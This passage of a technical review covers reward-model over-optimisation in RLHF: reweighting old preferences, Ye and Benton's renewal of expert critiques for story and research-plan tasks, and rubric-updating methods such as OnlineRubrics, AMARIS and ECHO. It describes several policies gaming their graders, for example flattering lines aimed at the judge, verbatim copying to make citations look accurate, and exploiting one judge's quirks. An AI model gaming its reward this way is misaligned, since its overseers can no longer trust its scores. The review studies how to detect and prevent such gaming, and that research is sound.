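| Short chatbot requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries and small on chatbot requests. Only the first row averages several runs. Training took 19% longer for the Pythia 1B policy. The method also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano both provided the labels and judged the results.

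Much of the gain seems to come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model, they also change the penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the starting one. In a single-run test on summaries, ordinary training scored 59.6%. Changing only the penalty, with the old reward model, raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The new penalty therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

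The weights were almost equal. Raw weights can vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues cap them and then raise them to the power 0.001. No pair's weight can then exceed 1.0023, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986. Such small differences seem unlikely to have added four points. Retraining the reward model may help by itself, but their ablations don't include a version retrained with equal weights.

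Larger weights would require far more data. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Part of the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a largest weight of 100 would take 10,000 times as many pairs. The method also requires the starting policy's probability for every answer in the dataset, which a developer may not have if another company's model wrote the answers.

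Even ideal weights couldn't supply information that the labels don't contain. The dataset held about 557,000 answers, so a kind of answer that the starting policy gives once in ten million tries would probably be missing from it. Such an answer has a valid weight in theory, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, but if training later makes that kind common, there is no old example to reweight. Old critiques would have the same limitation. If none of them mentions needless apologies, reweighting them won't teach the reward model to penalise apologies. That requires someone to read the policy's current answers and criticise them.

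## Renewing the feedback during training

Christine Ye and Joe Benton alternate between training the policy on a proxy and updating the proxy with an expert's feedback on the policy's current answers. They assume that the expert judges well but has time to review only a small share of those answers. They found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so the proxy has to be updated before it happens.

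### Two tasks, with models as experts

In the first task, Qwen3-8B writes a 1,000-word short story on a suggested topic. The expert is Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model. It is instructed to write a detailed critique that cites specific passages, deliberate about the score, and then give a score from 0 to 100. It is also told to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings.

In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a short proposal for AI alignment research and plans the best first experiment, which one researcher should be able to finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 is the expert, and its instructions define a score of 50 as the work of a median alignment researcher. The proposals came from two training programmes for researchers, and about 300 were used for training and 60 for testing.

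In both tasks, the proxy starts from the same model as the policy. This setup imitates, on a small scale, people supervising a model with a reward model no stronger than the model itself.

To see how much each policy could improve, the researchers first trained it directly on the expert's scores. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans, at a cost on the order of 100,000 graded answers. Longer training made the policies collapse into repetitive output, so the researchers cut these runs off by hand. They then rated every cheaper method by its performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of that improvement it achieved:

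$$\text{PGR}=\frac{J_{\text{method}}-J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{direct}}-J_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $J$ is the average expert score of the policy's answers. A method that raised the stories' score by 31 points would recover 31/39 of the gap, or about 80%.

The simplest baseline gives the proxy the expert's grading instructions but no feedback. It recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). These figures use the policy's score just before the expert reward began to fall, so even this baseline needs some expert grades to decide when to stop training. A second baseline used the expert's feedback to rewrite the policy's prompt without changing its weights. It recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

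### Changing the proxy's prompt

A proxy that is a language model can take in feedback through its prompt. Christine Ye and Joe Benton showed the expert model ten of the policy's answers, each graded by both the expert and the proxy, and had it write a rubric to correct the proxy's blind spots. They generated 20 rubrics for stories and 10 for plans, measured how well the proxy agreed with the expert when using each one, and used the best three together.

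The policy then trained for 50 steps at a time. After each stretch, the expert graded about 100 new answers, and training continued unless the expert reward had dropped by more than one standard deviation.

For stories, four rounds of this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert grades, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Writing each rubric took only ten grades. Most of the rest were used to choose between rubrics, which took 800 graded stories, and to check for over-optimisation.

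Almost all of the gain in expert reward came by the first revision of the rubrics. After that, the proxy soon gave nearly every story close to the maximum score, which left GRPO little to learn from.

For plans, rubrics recovered about 35% with roughly 30 times fewer grades than direct training, but this was no better than the 39% that the plain proxy recovered without a rubric. Haiku 4.5 was already a much better judge of its task than Qwen3-8B was, and may have had less to gain from written guidance.

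Examples worked even less well than rubrics. Putting five of the expert's complete gradings in the prompt sometimes gave high agreement with the expert at first, but the policy over-optimised against this proxy sooner than against one with a rubric. Only a version with separate examples for each story topic did better, recovering about 35% of the gap using around 5,000 grades. The same approach did not help with plans.

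### Changing the proxy's weights

Fine-tuning worked much better. The proxy learned to reproduce the expert's whole grading text (critique, deliberation and score), first on answers from the starting policy and then, at fixed intervals, on answers from the current one. The first batch has to be large, because with few examples, fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B agree with the expert less than it had before, and agreement recovered only with more data and more passes through it.

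| Run | Grades in the first batch | Grades in each later batch | Policy steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Christine Ye and Joe Benton report needing about 3 times fewer grades for the full recovery on stories, up to 20 times fewer for the 80% recovery, and 10 times fewer for plans. The rubric figures imply that direct training on stories took about 150,000 grades. Reductions of 3 and 20 times would then mean about 50,000 and 7,500 grades, which match the totals for the heavy and ultra-light budgets after three updates.

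People would still need a long time to write that many critiques. If someone took 15 minutes to read and criticise each story, 7,500 critiques would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

The lighter story runs fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. The researchers used the same training settings throughout to keep the runs comparable, and think that tuning them might have helped. The ultra-light budget may therefore have been enough for more than 80%.

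### Text without scores, and scores without text

Christine Ye and Joe Benton tested whether these proxies needed the expert's text to last, or whether the scores would have been enough. They discarded the critiques and trained a proxy with a scalar head to predict the expert's score for each story, using as much data as in the heavy run. Each update brought this proxy back into agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. The proxy trained on the full text went 800 steps between updates and recovered the whole gap.

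They also tried using text without scores. They showed the proxy the expert's critique of a story and had it write its own grading. They threw out any grading that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to write the rest without seeing the critique. This technique, called context distillation, lets the proxy learn from text in its own words, much as CLoud's reward head learned from critiques that CLoud had written.

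Context distillation from critiques alone recovered about 80% of the gap. Adding the expert's deliberation and score made no difference, and neither did copying the expert's text directly. All of these methods used the ultra-light number of graded stories, while the scalar proxy used nearly seven times as many and still failed sooner. This is encouraging for work with human experts, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to score it consistently on a 100-point scale.

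A weakness of this comparison is that the two kinds of proxy differ both in what they learned from and in how they score, since only one writes a critique first. Writing a critique first might make a proxy more robust whatever it was trained on. Raychev and colleagues' results count against that explanation, since policies trained with their reasoning judges were usually worse than those trained with the verdict-only judges. A cleaner test would be to train a proxy to reason before scoring and reward it only for matching the expert's number.

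The scalar proxy also used the same fine-tuning settings as the text-trained one, and different settings might have suited it better. Finally, as in the six-teacher comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of the expert's reasons from the effect of its overall opinion, which a critique usually reveals even without a score.

Simple preference labels can work well when the models are updated much more often. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy without critiques, updating both the policy and a reward model after every 64 preference labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. A larger reward model simulated the human choices and judged the final policies.

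Frequent updates alone weren't enough. Earlier versions of this training collapsed after a while, and Asghari and colleagues prevented that by adding a small constant to the learning signal. The signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats a second answer, minus one half, plus the constant. If an answer has a 70% chance of winning and the constant is 0.05, it gets +0.25 and the other answer gets −0.15, instead of +0.20 and −0.20. The scalar proxy in the story experiment had neither this adjustment nor such frequent updates, so its failure doesn't show that text is the only remedy.

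### Tracking agreement with the expert

To track the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's advantages, Christine Ye and Joe Benton calculated it separately for each prompt and then averaged over prompts:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}\mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}}\mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}}\mid x]}\right]$$

Here $A_{\text{exp}}$ and $A_{\text{pr}}$ are the expert and proxy advantages for an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The correlation is calculated separately for each prompt because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. If the proxy overrates every answer to a prompt for a dragon story by ten points, the error doesn't affect the policy's training, but it would distort a correlation over the raw scores from all prompts.

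The measure was useful for choosing between proxies of the same kind. Agreement varied by about ±0.1 among rubrics written by the same procedure, and rubrics with higher initial agreement usually trained better policies. The measure was less useful for comparing different kinds of proxy, because those with examples in their prompts could start with high agreement and still fail early. In later rounds with rubrics, the expert reward sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive.

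Putting new feedback in the prompt didn't fully restore a proxy's agreement with the expert. After 350 steps of training, proxies with newly written rubrics or examples generally agreed with the expert less than the first proxies had at the start. This may be because the policy's later stories are harder to tell apart.

### Choosing which answers to send

An expert with little time should presumably read the most informative answers. Christine Ye and Joe Benton compared three ways of choosing answers from a pool of about 100. The first chose them at random. The second chose those whose ten proxy grades varied most relative to their average. The third chose those where the proxy's and the expert's grades differed most, which doesn't reduce the expert's grading because it requires expert grades for the whole pool.

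None of the three methods made the proxy agree better with the expert, either at the start or after 350 steps. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same answers than between the averages for the three methods.

Asghari and colleagues benefited from selecting which pairs of answers to label. Their policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which of two answers would be preferred. The researchers requested a label for the pair on which these predictions varied most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the method selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral" rather than a pair in which both answers said positive.

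The two results are compatible. A prompt has room for only five to ten graded answers, and random variation in the resulting rubric could easily hide the effect of choosing those answers well. Asghari and colleagues chose thousands of pairs and used them to train the reward model's weights. Christine Ye and Joe Benton didn't test selection with fine-tuning, where it might have helped more.

### Fresh critiques or just more of them?

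The study's best evidence that the feedback needs renewing is in an appendix. Christine Ye and Joe Benton took the fine-tuned story proxies from three successive rounds and used each to train a new policy from scratch, without updating the proxy further. The second and third proxies could recover the full gap, but the first, fine-tuned only on the starting policy's stories, could not.

All three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the starting policy's. After several hundred steps, the two later proxies agreed with the expert better than the first did. One would expect this pattern if critiques of later stories taught the proxy about faults that the early stories didn't have.

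The later proxies were also trained on more critiques in total. A fourth proxy, trained on as many critiques but only of early stories, would have shown how much the extra data mattered. The equal agreement on early stories suggests that the extra data didn't matter much for those stories.

The evidence for renewing feedback is weaker for experiment plans. Over-optimisation was more sudden there, and further rounds of feedback, including fine-tuning, often didn't improve agreement much. Fine-tuning still closed the whole gap, so most of the improvement may have come from the first batch of critiques.

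### Limits of the study

The biggest limitation is that no people took part. Opus 4.1 was fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when it graded the same story repeatedly. A group of human editors would probably disagree more, write less feedback and get tired. Human readers also never rated the stories, so recovering 100% of the gap means only that Opus 4.1, which supplied the training feedback, scored them as highly as stories from direct training.

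The researchers ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. They say the differences between methods are large compared with the variation between runs, but runs that differed only in their random seed still varied significantly. Small differences, such as 35% against 39% for plans, are therefore weak evidence.

The size of the gap depends on when the researchers stopped direct training, which was a judgement call. Their story runs also had no KL penalty, so the policy could move away from its starting point faster than in many other training setups.

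### Rubrics that a model rewrites during training

Other researchers have a model revise the grading criteria instead of an expert. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) introduce OnlineRubrics, which starts with rubrics that people have written for each prompt. At every training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version of it. It turns any differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, usually about eight per prompt. This is meant to catch tricks that emerge during training, such as trying to persuade the grader with lines like "The following advice is the most relevant".

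In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a version of this idea to train a model of the same name, which searches the web and writes long answers with citations. GPT-4.1 read several of the policy's answers, along with what the policy had found online, and wrote positive criteria for useful new facts and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. To keep the list short, the researchers dropped any criterion on which all the answers scored the same and kept those that separated the answers best.

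Both methods rely mainly on the current answers. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of earlier training. One model diagnoses every answer, and a second summarises the diagnoses, looks up similar problems from earlier in training and edits the rubric. The second model can detect whether a previous edit failed, or raise the standard once the policy easily meets the existing criteria.

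ECHO renews the critic itself. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained agents for tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments, where the environment or an official evaluator provides the score. A critic writes eight critiques of an attempt, the policy tries again with each one, and both models learn from the new scores. If an attempt's score goes from $s_o$ to $s_r$, the critic's reward is

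$$r_c=\ln\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}$$

The critic's reward is 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95. This encourages the critic to look for the small faults that remain in good attempts.

The table compares each method with a version whose rubric or critic stayed fixed.

| Method | Gain over the fixed version | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 2.4 after correcting for length | Eight comparisons by o3-mini for each prompt at each step |
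| DR Tulu | Up to 2 points, averaged over three tests | New criteria from GPT-4.1 for each question at each step |
| AMARIS | 1.7 points, averaged over seven tests | 2.7 million tokens per step, 5% more training time |
| ECHO | 8.3 points with a 4B policy, 6.0 with a 7B policy, averaged over four tasks | 11% to 25% more training time than GRPO without a critic |

These gains are small compared with those from fine-tuning on an expert's critiques, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The largest rubric gain was in the AlpacaEval win rate, which rose from 30.0% to 46.4% with fixed human rubrics and to 55.0% with OnlineRubrics. After correction for answer length, the three figures are 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%, so most of the gain seems to come from longer answers, though OnlineRubrics kept a small advantage.

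The ECHO figures probably overstate the harm from an outdated critic. The critic and the policy start as the same untrained model, and Li and colleagues seem to have frozen the critic from the start. If so, the comparison is between a trained critic and an untrained one, rather than between a current critic and an outdated one. (The paper reports a 9.25-point drop for the 4B policy, but the published scores give 8.3.) With the frozen critic, both policies did slightly worse on average than with no critic, so bad critiques can do more harm than good.

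There is better evidence that the critiques themselves need to change. On the shopping task, the share of ECHO's critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. A teacher that had read only early attempts would probably have identified precise errors less often.

### When renewal has to happen

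Wu and colleagues ran a test much like the retraining experiment with story proxies. They froze the final rubric from an AMARIS run and trained a new policy with it from the beginning.

| Rubric | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|
| First version, frozen | 53.1 |
| Revised during training, without memory | 53.2 |
| Final version, frozen | 54.5 |
| Revised during training, with memory | 54.8 |

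The frozen final rubric gave nearly all of the benefit, and the remaining difference of about 0.2 points is too small to mean much. In both studies, then, a scorer that had learned from a drifting policy could train a new policy without further updates. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning what goes wrong later in training, which a developer might need to do only once. Wu and colleagues caution that a different kind of policy could fail in ways the old rubric wouldn't cover.

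Delays in updating the rubric also had little effect on the results. Training took 92% longer when it waited for each AMARIS revision, but only 5% longer when revisions ran in the background, which left the rubric at most one version behind. Both methods used about as much computation in total, around a billion tokens for a 400-step run.

Renewing the feedback doesn't always require a strong model either. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, 1,000 steps of training raised the average score by 4.4 points instead of 5.7. The weaker rubric writer could still compare several answers, which the policy can't do while writing a single answer.

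Later work focuses on deciding when a criterion has stopped being useful. *RARE* (2026) replaces saturated criteria with checks for the differences that remain, and rescores the same answers before the policy learns from them. *CARE* (2026) looks for an answer that scores as high as a reference answer but is clearly worse. Such an answer means that a criterion has a loophole or is missing.

Both leave a model to decide what counts as worse, so the renewed rubric can miss the same flaws that the model misses. A second judge is a partial safeguard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the policy's answers every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from a different model family. If one judge always scores answers five points higher, the gap between their scores stays constant, but a gap that widens during training suggests that the policy is learning to score well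 with the training judge in particular. This check is cheaper than asking people, but it can't reveal a preference that both judges share.
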